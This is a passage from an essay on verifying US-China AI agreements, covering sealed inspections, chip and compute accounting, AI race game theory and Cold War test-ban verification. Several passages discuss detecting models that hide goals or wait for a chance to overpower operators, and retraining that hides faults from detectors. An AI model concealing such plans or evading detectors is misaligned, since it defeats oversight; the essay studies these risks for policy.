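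The company then has to show that it actually uses this model, since it could have committed to a harmless one and be running another. Baker and colleagues describe two ways to check. Chips could attach a digital signature to each result, certifying which model and input produced it. Alternatively, inspectors could rerun a random sample of the company's past computations in a secure place and see whether they get approximately the same results. The same model doesn't always produce exactly the same output from the same input, so someone has to decide how large a difference to allow.

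Random checks are good at finding large substitutions but usually miss rare ones. If 2% of a company's answers came from an undeclared model, a sample of 200 would include at least one of them 98% of the time. If only one answer in 10,000 came from that model, a sample of the same size would include one 2% of the time. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months, and they admit that a model might be dangerous even if nobody runs it on that scale. A company might use its most capable model only in-house, on a small fraction of its machines.

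In the fourth step, the inspectors run the test. The company won't reveal its model's weights, and the inspectors won't reveal their questions because the company could train its model to pass them. One solution is a *secure enclave*, a protected area of a chip that decrypts each side's data only for a program both have approved. The chip then signs the result to certify that this program produced it. Nvidia and Huawei have released or announced versions of this technology. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined.

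Tests between a British institute and a friendly American company show that the procedure can work, but not that it would withstand a hostile state. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that existing AI chips may not be secure enough to withstand one. Security researchers have often broken into protected hardware, sometimes with very little money, and found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions in 2024 alone. Chinese inspectors who relied on an Nvidia chip would also be trusting an American supplier.

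They could instead use a small *trusted cluster* that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply and operate the chips, so they could trust the result. The company's guards would control everything that left the room. They would block stray wires and radio signals, perhaps with a metal cage around the cluster, and search people for storage devices on the way out. Large amounts of data could enter, but only a few characters could leave. The company might have to convert its code to run on the inspectors' chips. Nobody has yet shown that rival governments would accept this arrangement, but it depends less on a perfect chip and more on guards and walls, which governments have long experience with.

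Finally, the cluster releases the agreed result. If this is just "pass" or "fail", it contains one bit of information. A model with a trillion eight-bit weights contains eight trillion bits, so nobody could reconstruct it from a few such answers. The inspected side can check the size of the output without seeing the questions.

A long series of small disclosures can still reveal secrets. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* warns that routine compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combines them with satellite images, hiring records and electricity use. The rival could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI. The article therefore calls for "filterability", which means the inspected government can verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. It concedes that whether this is possible against a hostile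 state "remains conjecture".

### A sealed test can't follow a lead

The procedure suits a fixed test, but looking for a hidden goal requires a more open-ended investigation. An inspector who receives only "pass" or "fail" can't follow up a suspicious answer or search the training data, as the successful teams in the auditing contest could. Baker and colleagues say that people or AI agents might be able to test a model interactively inside the secure environment, but that human testers would make secrets harder to protect.

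Building even a simple probe requires knowing how many activations the model has, which reveals something about its design. The inspectors could avoid this by supplying labelled examples and an agreed program that builds the probe automatically inside the cluster. But they would then be relying on a probe they had never seen, on a model they couldn't examine. Nobody has a confirmed example of what the probe is meant to detect, either.

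Scher and Thiergart suggest using an AI inspector that both governments trust. It could examine a model as freely as a human auditor, report only its conclusion and then erase its memory. They say this would require favourable developments in AI. The governments would also have to solve a smaller version of the original problem by establishing that the inspector was not itself misaligned, perhaps in the same way as the model it was inspecting.

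Officials would find a sealed verdict even harder to act on than the readings Greenblatt had in mind, because the inspectors could show Beijing only the word "fail". The American company could examine its own model further, and it might report in good faith that the test had raised a false alarm. Beijing could not judge that explanation without more access.

The governments could use a less demanding check, in which American and Chinese researchers each run a published test at home. Inspectors would then need to confirm only that the other side had run the test properly on its best model and reported the true score. This would remove the suspicion that a laboratory had invented or hidden its result. People who already have access to each model would do the exploratory work, although neither government could be sure that the other's researchers had looked very hard.

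### Checking computing power is easier

Most proposals, including the one by Scher and colleagues, would check how much computing power a country uses to train AI rather than what goals its models have. Scher and Thiergart studied a limit on the size of training runs because it is simple to analyse. They thought a better agreement might require developers to show that their models were safe, but that AI safety was too poorly understood for them to say how anyone would verify this.

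Inspectors would start by finding the chips. They could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. They might also locate a chip remotely by timing its reply to a server. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. This works only if nobody can extract the secret key that identifies the chip. Scher and Thiergart think it more reliable to track chips from the factory than to search for hidden data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and developers can now spread a training run across many sites.

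Then the inspectors account for the chips' time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the inspectors can confirm how 6.9 million of them were used, only 300,000 are left, so a banned training run that needs 5 million could not have taken place there that month. The method becomes less decisive as data centres grow. With a million chips, an error of 2% leaves 14.4 million chip-hours unexplained, enough for almost three such runs. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so the same number of unexplained chip-hours could produce a more capable model each year.

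Another approach would make large training runs impractical. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. The governments could therefore allow groups of, say, 128 chips to communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside the group. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

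All this reveals much less than inspecting a model's weights would, but still reveals something. *Proving the Negative* points out that one cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. A monitor checking only the size of a training run might also learn how quickly a country could mobilise its chips and where the bottlenecks were.

Hidden chips matter just as much when inspectors are checking a model's goals, because a government that wants to conceal a dangerous model will exploit the weakest check. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 90% of the time but a secret cluster only 30% of the time, a government that cheats carefully will build the secret cluster, and the whole system will catch it only about 30% of the time. So governments would have to track chips even if they cared only about what their AI systems were planning.

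### How much of this exists

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification to make up for weak checks. Each layer would cover every step from declarations to hidden clusters, so that one could catch what another missed.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into AI chips | Chips keep signed records of what they run | Today's chips are probably not secure enough |
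| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether chips did more work than declared | Measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | A government may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff about agreed topics | Staff may lie convincingly |
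| National intelligence | Each government spies on the other | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The layers that rely on people need the least preparation. They also make the technical layers harder to evade, since tampering with thousands of chips requires accomplices, who might report it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. An engineer could report that managers had hidden an alarming test result, which no power meter would detect. But staff can't report an AI's plan if nobody at the company has discovered it, and fewer people will be in a position to report problems as AI does more of the work.

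Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical difficulty they identified, but they expect a determined state could evade the verification layers based on chips and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Many components remain unbuilt or untested. They estimate that replacing 4 million insecure chips, roughly what Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023, would cost $120 billion. Separate sensors could work with existing chips, but precise measurements might require one sensor per chip, or millions in total. Using one per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

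Scher and Thiergart give a similar account of timing. International inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately if governments let them in, but the great majority of the mechanisms they studied need years of research. One exception is a tamper-resistant processor attached to an AI chip to monitor it. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They also point out that governments can often make up for missing technology by granting more physical access. But this access exposes secrets, so governments that wanted an agreement quickly would have to accept more of the risk that Coe and Vaynman describe.

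The technology was still a goal in 2026. In July, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also want the government to speed up work on verification between parties that distrust each other. They aren't sure that slowing AI down would do more good than harm, but they argue that it won't be possible without preparation.

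### What rivals could safely build together

Inspectors and hosts would both trust equipment more easily if their own engineers had helped design it. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues compared four kinds of joint work by how much each might improve a rival's AI, expose secrets or create chances for sabotage (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). They judged researching verification methods and writing shared protocols to be less risky than building shared infrastructure or evaluating models together.

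Protocols mostly consist of what both sides already know, and much verification research is about ways to confirm a claim without revealing anything new about a model. The research still has risks, because engineers who design a monitoring device may need to know a good deal about the rival's chips, and one side might plant a hidden flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also raise the possibility of an international research cluster, which could test verification methods on shared safety experiments before anyone relied on them to inspect a secret model.

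A test for dangerous planning is an evaluation, which is one of the riskier categories, but much of that risk comes from testing what a model can do. Techniques that draw out a model's best performance can help a rival improve its own models, and a test of hacking ability may require secret knowledge about computer defences. Bucknall and colleagues see less danger in testing whether a model tends to produce false or biased content. A test for deception is closer to this kind of test, so the two countries might be able to develop one together and leave the harder question of access to each other's weights until later.

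Chinese and Western researchers have started to discuss such arrangements. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) describe three complementary approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure (roughly, inspectors, cryptography, and features of chips and data centres). They say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies.

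They also examine how to turn the aims of AI governance into concrete claims that someone can check. A limit on training can be stated as a maximum number of calculations. It is much harder to write a checkable claim that a model has no plan to overpower its operators, because the two governments would first have to agree on what measurement would show the claim to be false.

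## Could verification make the race worse?

Suppose the two governments agree on a test, run it on both countries' best models and find no dangerous planning. This is good news if the models are safe. But if fear of the danger was the main thing holding both sides back, the result could restart the race.

### When the test finds nothing

Suppose both governments start out putting the danger at 40%, which is high enough for two governments with moderate trust in each other to take care. They believe their detector catches 90% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. It finds nothing, so the odds of danger become:

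(0.40 / 0.60) × (0.10 / 0.95) ≈ 0.07

This is a probability of about 7%. Racing pays again, because 7% is well below the 25% threshold in the earlier payoff example.

Suppose the detector actually catches only 50% of dangerous systems. The correct odds of danger are then (0.40 / 0.60) × (0.50 / 0.95) ≈ 0.35, a probability of 26%. Care could still be the better choice at that probability, but only if each government were about 95% sure that the other would also choose it. Instead, both governments race because they think the danger is only a quarter as great as it is.

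Governments could easily overrate a detector this badly if they judged it by how well it catches ordinary lies, because a plan to wait for an opportunity may be much harder to detect.

Testing leaves the governments worse off if they would otherwise have taken care, but much better off if they would have raced, even when they trust the detector far too much. In the payoff example, each averages 50 if both take care without testing, and −10 if both race at a 40% risk. If they test first, then race after a clean result and take care after a positive one, each averages 44 if the detector is as good as they think, and 20 if it catches only half of dangerous systems. Washington and Beijing look more like governments that would have raced.

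The example also leaves out the downside of delay. If AI is safe, slowing it down postpones new medicines and other benefits, so speeding up after an accurate clean result may be reasonable.

The two governments may interpret the same result differently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even developers who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious may determine the outcome. If each government has an independent 20% chance of wrongly taking a clean result as permission to race, there is a 36% chance that at least one will, and the other then has reason to follow.

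The governments could guard against this by deciding beforehand what they may do after a clean result. With these starting beliefs, a clean result lowers the estimate below 25% only if the detector catches more than about 53% of dangerous systems. The governments could agree to disregard clean results until a detector has reached that rate on the kind of plan they fear. Nobody can currently show that a detector reaches it on plans in which the system waits for an opportunity.

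The governments could also agree that a clean result permits one more training run and then another test, instead of ending the agreement. A reassuring result would make the agreement harder to sustain, though not impossible. At a 7% risk, a government that breaks the agreement gains about 37 immediately and loses about 10 in every later round, so it should keep the agreement if it expects at least four more rounds. At a 2% risk, it would have to expect at least 16.

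### Showing rivals who is ahead

Inspectors who look for a hidden plan may also learn how capable a model is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early argument that this kind of knowledge can be dangerous, using a game in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a skill level, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The team's enmity, e, is 0 if it doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

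Suppose every team knows every other team's skill, and the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the rival can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The rival won't try to overtake if

s ≤ Δ / e

The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if the gap Δ is larger than e. When e is 0.8, a leader with a gap of 0.6 chooses a safety of 0.75, which means a 25% chance of disaster. If the gap is 0.2, it chooses 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%.

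A team that knows only its own skill takes big risks if it is weak, because it will probably lose otherwise, and smaller risks if it is strong. The most skilled team still wins, so the winner takes big risks only when all the teams are weak. When skill varies a lot, all the teams are weak less often than two teams are close in skill.

The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams. The highest possible skill is μ, and when μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

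| Enmity (e) | μ | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams are safest when they don't even know their own skill, but governments whose companies have already built powerful models can't return to that position, so they must choose between the last two columns. Openness makes disaster more likely between bitter enemies, but it can help when rivals are less hostile and cutting corners makes a big difference.

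Every team in this game already knows exactly how risky it is to cut corners, so the result is a reason to hide capability but doesn't count against sharing evidence of danger. The teams also can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can interfere with building trust, which makes agreements harder to reach.

The most skilled team always wins in that game unless it chooses to be too careful. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If k₁ and k₂ are two states' levels of skill minus safety, the chance that state 1 wins is:

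exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

The number m measures how *decisive* the race is, meaning how much a small lead matters. A state that leads by 0.2 wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 77% when m is 6, and 98% when m is 20.

When two states can see each other's capabilities, they compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but both cut back on safety if they learn that they are close. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness was safer than secrecy when m was below about 6, and more dangerous above that. At lower values of m, luck matters more, so a state gains less by cutting corners, and learning that the race is close does less harm.

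Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both possibilities with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to convince the United States that it was far behind and should give up. He offered no proof. The US Air Force thought the country was far behind, and the United States rushed to build missiles of its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles to its own 40. The researchers think that credible disclosure might have prevented this race. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, instead sped up the space race by showing publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. President Eisenhower, who had given speed a low priority, hurried the American programme, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later.

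These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it. The missile race counts somewhat against it, because the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after learning that it was well ahead. Perhaps the programme had too much momentum to stop, but if so, a government that learns the truth late may not act on it.

Two recent papers give some support to the worry about revealing capability. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a game in which a frontrunner may race if it is confident of winning but can be restrained by doubt about who would win. An inspection might remove that doubt by revealing each side's capability.

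AI competition may also become more like a decisive race as the technology advances. If AI systems can build their successors, a lead of a few weeks could become permanent. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect openness to be safer early in a race and secrecy to be safer in the final stages, which suggests that if governments compare capabilities at all, they should do so early. They also warn that hype about rapid and certain progress can make states take needless risks. They cite the excitement about language models in 2023, which now looks better founded than they thought.

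Once rivals have an agreement, though, hiding capability becomes a problem. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) considers AI firms that have agreed to slow down but can see each other's progress only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by breaking the agreement. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers firms that face such a high risk of disaster that each would stop if, and only if, its rivals did. When these firms can't observe one another well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the others will give up first.

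Governments might therefore begin with a sealed test that reports only whether a model is dangerous, and disclose more about capability once they have a deal to protect. Even a sealed test would reveal something about capability, because a rival that learns a model is plotting a takeover also learns that the model is advanced enough to plot one.

### Spending safety on speed

A reliable detector makes AI safer to use, and governments may respond by deploying AI more aggressively. Economists call this *risk compensation*. Suppose a government refuses to deploy a system with a 20% chance of causing a disaster, but would accept 10%. If a detector caught half of the dangerous cases, the government would deploy the system, and the risk from it would rise from zero to 10%.

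*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, studies this using a model of a race between two states. The states learn more about a technology over time, at rates that depend partly on chance. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version gives it a better chance of winning but a higher chance of causing a disaster that harms both states.

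In one of their examples, enmity is fairly low and the cautious version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it. One state starts ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of disaster, both states can hold off from deploying it, and if the laggard catches up, they use only the cautious version. Below about 17%, each state always deploys the most powerful version it has. Safety research that cut this risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Cutting the risk further would then make a disaster less likely, because both states would already be deploying their most powerful versions.

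Making a technology safer is more likely to reduce the total risk when enmity between rivals is high. Bitter rivals may already be deploying their most dangerous systems, so they can't respond to better safety by taking much more risk. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work until it can reduce the danger substantially. This advice is awkward for detector developers, because researchers improve their methods by publishing early versions and seeing where they fail. The advice matters most when a detector works well enough to reassure a government without protecting it.

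### Repairing your own systems first

Shulman imagined both governments learning about the danger together. But if one government got a detector first, it could find and repair faults in its own models and continue developing them. Amodei hopes interpretability will work somewhat like an MRI scan, which a doctor uses to diagnose a disease and then to see whether the treatment is working. A detector that worked this way would be very good for safety, but it would also remove some of that government's reason to slow down.

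In the payoff example, a government that puts the risk at 40% gets 50 if both sides take care and 20 if it races alone. If it can cut the risk from its own models to 10%, it gets 80 by racing alone. Its rival then sees this government speeding up but cannot know that its models are safer.

However, the country that owns the detector has a selfish reason to share it, since a disaster caused by a rival's unrepaired systems would harm both countries. Amodei told Schneider that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods, which include interpretability. A government might still hesitate if the same research would help its rival build more capable models.

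Fixing a model in response to what a detector finds can also make the detector less reliable. Amodei compares interpretability to a hidden exam, which is an independent check only if developers don't train the model to pass it. He therefore recommends being very hesitant to train on interpretability results, and not checking them too often during a single production run, because each result can influence the next round of training.

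Suppose each attempt at repair has a 50% chance of removing a fault and a 10% chance of hiding it from the detector, and otherwise changes nothing. A developer that keeps trying until its model passes will have a hidden fault one time in six. A rival that saw only the final clean result would not know how many attempts came before it, so governments would need to share the failed results too.

### Building a lead and spending it

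Amodei proposes a competitive alternative that doesn't require Beijing's agreement. In 2025, he argued that controls on chip exports to China could give the United States and other democracies a "security buffer" of one or two years. They could spend part of that time improving interpretability before building the most powerful systems, and still finish ahead. He gave Schneider the example of a country with a two-year lead that spends six months making its systems safe.

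The United States could also widen its lead by developing AI faster, but that would leave less time for safety. Amodei prefers to rely on export controls because they widen the lead by slowing China. He fears that if the two countries' AI is about equally advanced, Americans will have no good options and will have to worry both that China's systems are unsafe and that China will use them to dominate everyone else.

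Anthropic's *2028* (2026) restated this strategy in May. It called for a lead of 12 to 24 months, warning that close competition could push companies to release models without prudent safety tests and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also argued that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage.

The strategy has some support in the race model that Armstrong and colleagues analysed, in which a leader can take more safety precautions when its lead is bigger. A government that is comfortably ahead can also act on its detector's warnings without first persuading a suspicious rival that they are genuine. If Beijing refuses to cooperate, Washington may be able to slow down only if it has a lead.

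But the lead may be too short. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that it was "at least several months", and Brookings describes the leading Chinese models as several months or more behind. A country with a six-month lead would lose all of it if it used six months for safety work. In 2025 Amodei expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose advanced models within 5 to 10 years, but thought that extremely powerful AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Even a two-year lead wouldn't cover most of that gap. He argued, however, that interpretability is useful before it is fully reliable, since every advance makes it easier to find problems.

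A modest lead could be the most dangerous kind. In a draft paper, Stafford and colleagues found that a laggard far behind tends to give up, while one close enough to win by taking big risks may take them if enmity is high. Under those conditions, the risk of disaster can fall if the laggard catches up. The leader may also rush, to win before the laggard causes a disaster. Export controls might produce this situation if they kept China several months behind, with good models and a growing fear of losing. Stafford and colleagues caution against drawing general conclusions about whether to widen or narrow a gap, and think reducing enmity may be more effective.

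Export controls may do the reverse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when a country races, its opponents become more likely to race too, so racing may not be in that country's interest. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to curb China's AI with "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Such suspicion makes Beijing less likely to believe an American report of danger, however good the detector. The Chinese delegates' focus on export controls at the 2024 talks is also hard to reconcile with the claim that safety talks go best from a position of strength.

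China also has no assurance that the United States would use its lead to work on safety, especially since Amodei himself doubts that companies would slow down. An American promise to stop and check its models would be more credible if outsiders could confirm that the country had stopped, so the competitive strategy also needs some verification to reassure anyone.

A leader could use its advantage to bargain. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager describe a pact in which the laggard gives up one risky kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent, since countries that give up nuclear weapons under it get help with peaceful nuclear technology. But when the rewards for winning are high, the pact works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small, so they need a fair idea of who is ahead, and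 revealing capability could help them reach a deal.

Governments can't do much about how decisive the race is, but they have more control over how they use a detector:

| Condition | More likely to build trust | More likely to feed a race |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the detector | Both governments can build it and run it on their own models | One government keeps it, repairs its own models and presses on |
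| Whether they share results | Both see every result, including failed tests and repeated repairs | Each publishes only the results that suit it |
| Whether tests reveal capability | Early tests report only danger, and the two sides disclose more once they have a deal to protect | Bitter rivals discover, late in a decisive race, that they are almost level |
| How they treat false negatives | A clean result counts only if the detector has worked on similar plans | Both treat "nothing found" as "safe" |
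| Whether they agreed on a response | Both know beforehand what a positive or clean result requires and allows | Each decides afterwards, when it knows which response would favour it |

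## Has shared technical evidence helped rivals agree before?

No government has yet had to negotiate over technical evidence of what an AI is planning, but rival governments have negotiated over other technical evidence. When judging these cases, it helps to distinguish three things: evidence that a danger exists, evidence that a party is complying, and the interests that made a deal attractive.

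| Case | Evidence of danger | Evidence of compliance | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Strong for fallout from tests in the open air | Easy to get for open-air tests, disputed for underground ones | Leaders wanted a ban, weapons laboratories wanted to keep testing |
| Ozone layer | A theory at first, then measured losses | National reports, later backed by air samples | Substitutes turned out to be cheap |
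| Climate | Strong and widely accepted | Fairly good for fossil fuels | Each country pays for its own cuts and shares the benefit |
| Biological weapons | Little disputed | The treaty provided for none | Washington had given the weapons up, Moscow secretly wanted them |

### The experts at Geneva

In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how fallout became the first reason for a test ban. Washington and Moscow soon disagreed about inspections. The Soviets wanted a ban first, because they thought inspections without one would help American spies. The Americans wanted inspections settled first, because they thought a closed society could test in secret.

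President Eisenhower proposed that scientists work out the monitoring before the politicians negotiated. Khrushchev objected that a ban was a political matter, but gave way, and experts from both sides met in Geneva in July and August 1958. They readily agreed on how to detect explosions in the air and the sea. A deep underground explosion was harder, because it could be detected only by the seismic waves it sent through the earth, and earthquakes send out similar waves. The experts had data from just one such test, an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.)

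The experts had one accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, so the ground at some stations should first move down. The Western experts pointed out that anyone could make "up" look like "down" by switching a few wires in the instrument, so they would not rely on stations run by the country under suspicion.

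The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. The Americans calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. Both sides accepted a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts, which the British thought would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. That network would leave between 20 and 100 unexplained events a year. The West wanted to send inspectors to all of them, and the Soviets wanted a veto over inspections.

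### The same data, interpreted two ways

The agreement lasted about four months. In January 1959 the Americans announced that new underground tests in Nevada had produced weaker signals than expected, so the proposed network would work only for explosions of 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. An American physicist then calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity might make its signal 300 times weaker. The Soviets asked why a country that was serious about a ban would spend money on ways to evade one.

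The experts met again in late 1959, and Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, used the transcripts to show how they argued. The Soviets wanted to exclude readings from stations at distances where signals are unusually weak, and the Americans wanted to keep them. Each side fitted its own formula for the seismic magnitude M of an explosion of Y kilotons:

American: M = 3.65 + log Y

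Soviet: M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y

For one kiloton, log Y is zero, so the formulas give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so this small difference greatly changed the estimated number of earthquakes that monitors would have to distinguish from a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans estimated 25,000 a year, and the Soviets estimated 3,000.

Every scientist sided with his own government. In the American delegation, Hans Bethe, a leading supporter of a ban, and Albert Latter, a declared opponent, both defended the cavity theory. In 1962, Robert Gilpin accused the Soviets of making specious arguments, but Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved what they said, or that Washington had told its own scientists to disagree. The data were uncertain enough for each side to interpret them honestly in its own favour.

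The dispute also shows a weakness in agreeing on tests and terms beforehand. The chief Soviet expert treated the 1958 report as binding, and his team dismissed the new American data partly because the seismograph didn't match the one the report specified. A US-China agreement on how to test AI would need a procedure for admitting new evidence, or a government could use the agreement to justify ignoring that evidence.

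### A treaty without underground tests

Talks continued for nearly four more years, and much of the argument was about how many inspections the Soviet Union should accept each year. By early 1963 the Americans had come down from 20 to between 8 and 10, and Khrushchev offered 2 or 3. That summer the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty did not provide for inspections, and each government would rely on its own instruments.

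The treaty banned the tests that caused fallout, which were also the easiest to detect. It allowed underground tests, so the weapons laboratories could keep working. The American military chiefs supported it on condition that an extensive underground programme continue, and the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. The danger of fallout, the ease of detection and the interest in continued weapons development all favoured banning some tests and allowing others in this way, so it is unclear from the treaty which mattered most.

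Richards and Zavales argue that doubts about seismology did much to prevent a complete ban, which the American, Soviet and British leaders all apparently favoured. But they report that a complete ban would probably not have won enough support in Congress even if the two sides had agreed on the number of inspections.

The doubts turned out to be wrong. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew the true number was about zero. The method the experts had relied on in 1958 worked poorly because background noise often hid the first movement of the ground. But researchers found that earthquakes produce much stronger surface waves than explosions whose waves through the earth's interior are equally strong. They published this in 1963, too late to affect the talks. By the late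 1960s, monitoring was as good as the Americans had wanted in 1963, and the network designed at Geneva would have been about ten times better still.

This is encouraging for people who hope AI detectors will improve, but the failed talks had helped produce the improvement in seismic detection. Washington increased its funding for seismology more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s. Officials who reject an agreement because today's instruments are weak may be wrongly assuming that the instruments will stay weak.

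### A false charge of cheating

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Monitors now had to estimate the *yield*, the energy an explosion releases, and the Americans had based their formula for this mainly on tests in Nevada. Hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of the seismic energy, while the cold, solid rock beneath the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. A Soviet explosion therefore looked larger than an American one with the same yield. A 1965 test in Alaska had already shown how large the error could be, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion.

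van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, recount what happened next. In 1977 the scientific advisers to the Air Force's monitoring centre agreed that it needed to correct for the difference. To be sure of not underestimating Soviet tests, however, they chose a correction about half as large as the data suggested. As a result, the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations through most of the 1980s. The *Executive Summary* of a 1988 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviets appeared to be observing the limit. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above 150 kilotons, but when analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many of those seemed to break the limit too.

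Caution of this kind is tempting for anyone who sets the threshold of an AI detector, but a rival will remember the false accusations.

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, helped to correct the mistake. In May 1986, while Moscow had suspended its own tests, the NRDC agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put monitoring stations near both countries' test sites. American seismologists set up the first station in Kazakhstan within six weeks. Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) called it the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site. By the end of August there were three, each about 200 kilometres from the site.

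Cochran (1987) reports in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that when the Soviets resumed testing in 1987, they made the team switch the stations off around each test. The stations could still record American tests. Seismic waves lose as much strength travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as in the other direction, so measurements of American explosions could improve the correction for Soviet ones without revealing Soviet secrets. The first results were consistent with Soviet compliance.

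Cochran, who led the project for the NRDC, says the Reagan administration obstructed it. American officials wouldn't let Soviet seismologists visit the Nevada stations unless they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of Washington's preferred measuring device.

### Two explosions, measured by both sides

That device, CORRTEX, is an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes and shortens the cable, and analysts estimate the yield from how fast this happens and the properties of the rock. Moscow preferred seismic measurements. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*, the two governments agreed in December 1987 to try both methods. In this Joint Verification Experiment, each would measure an explosion of between 100 and 150 kilotons at the other's site.

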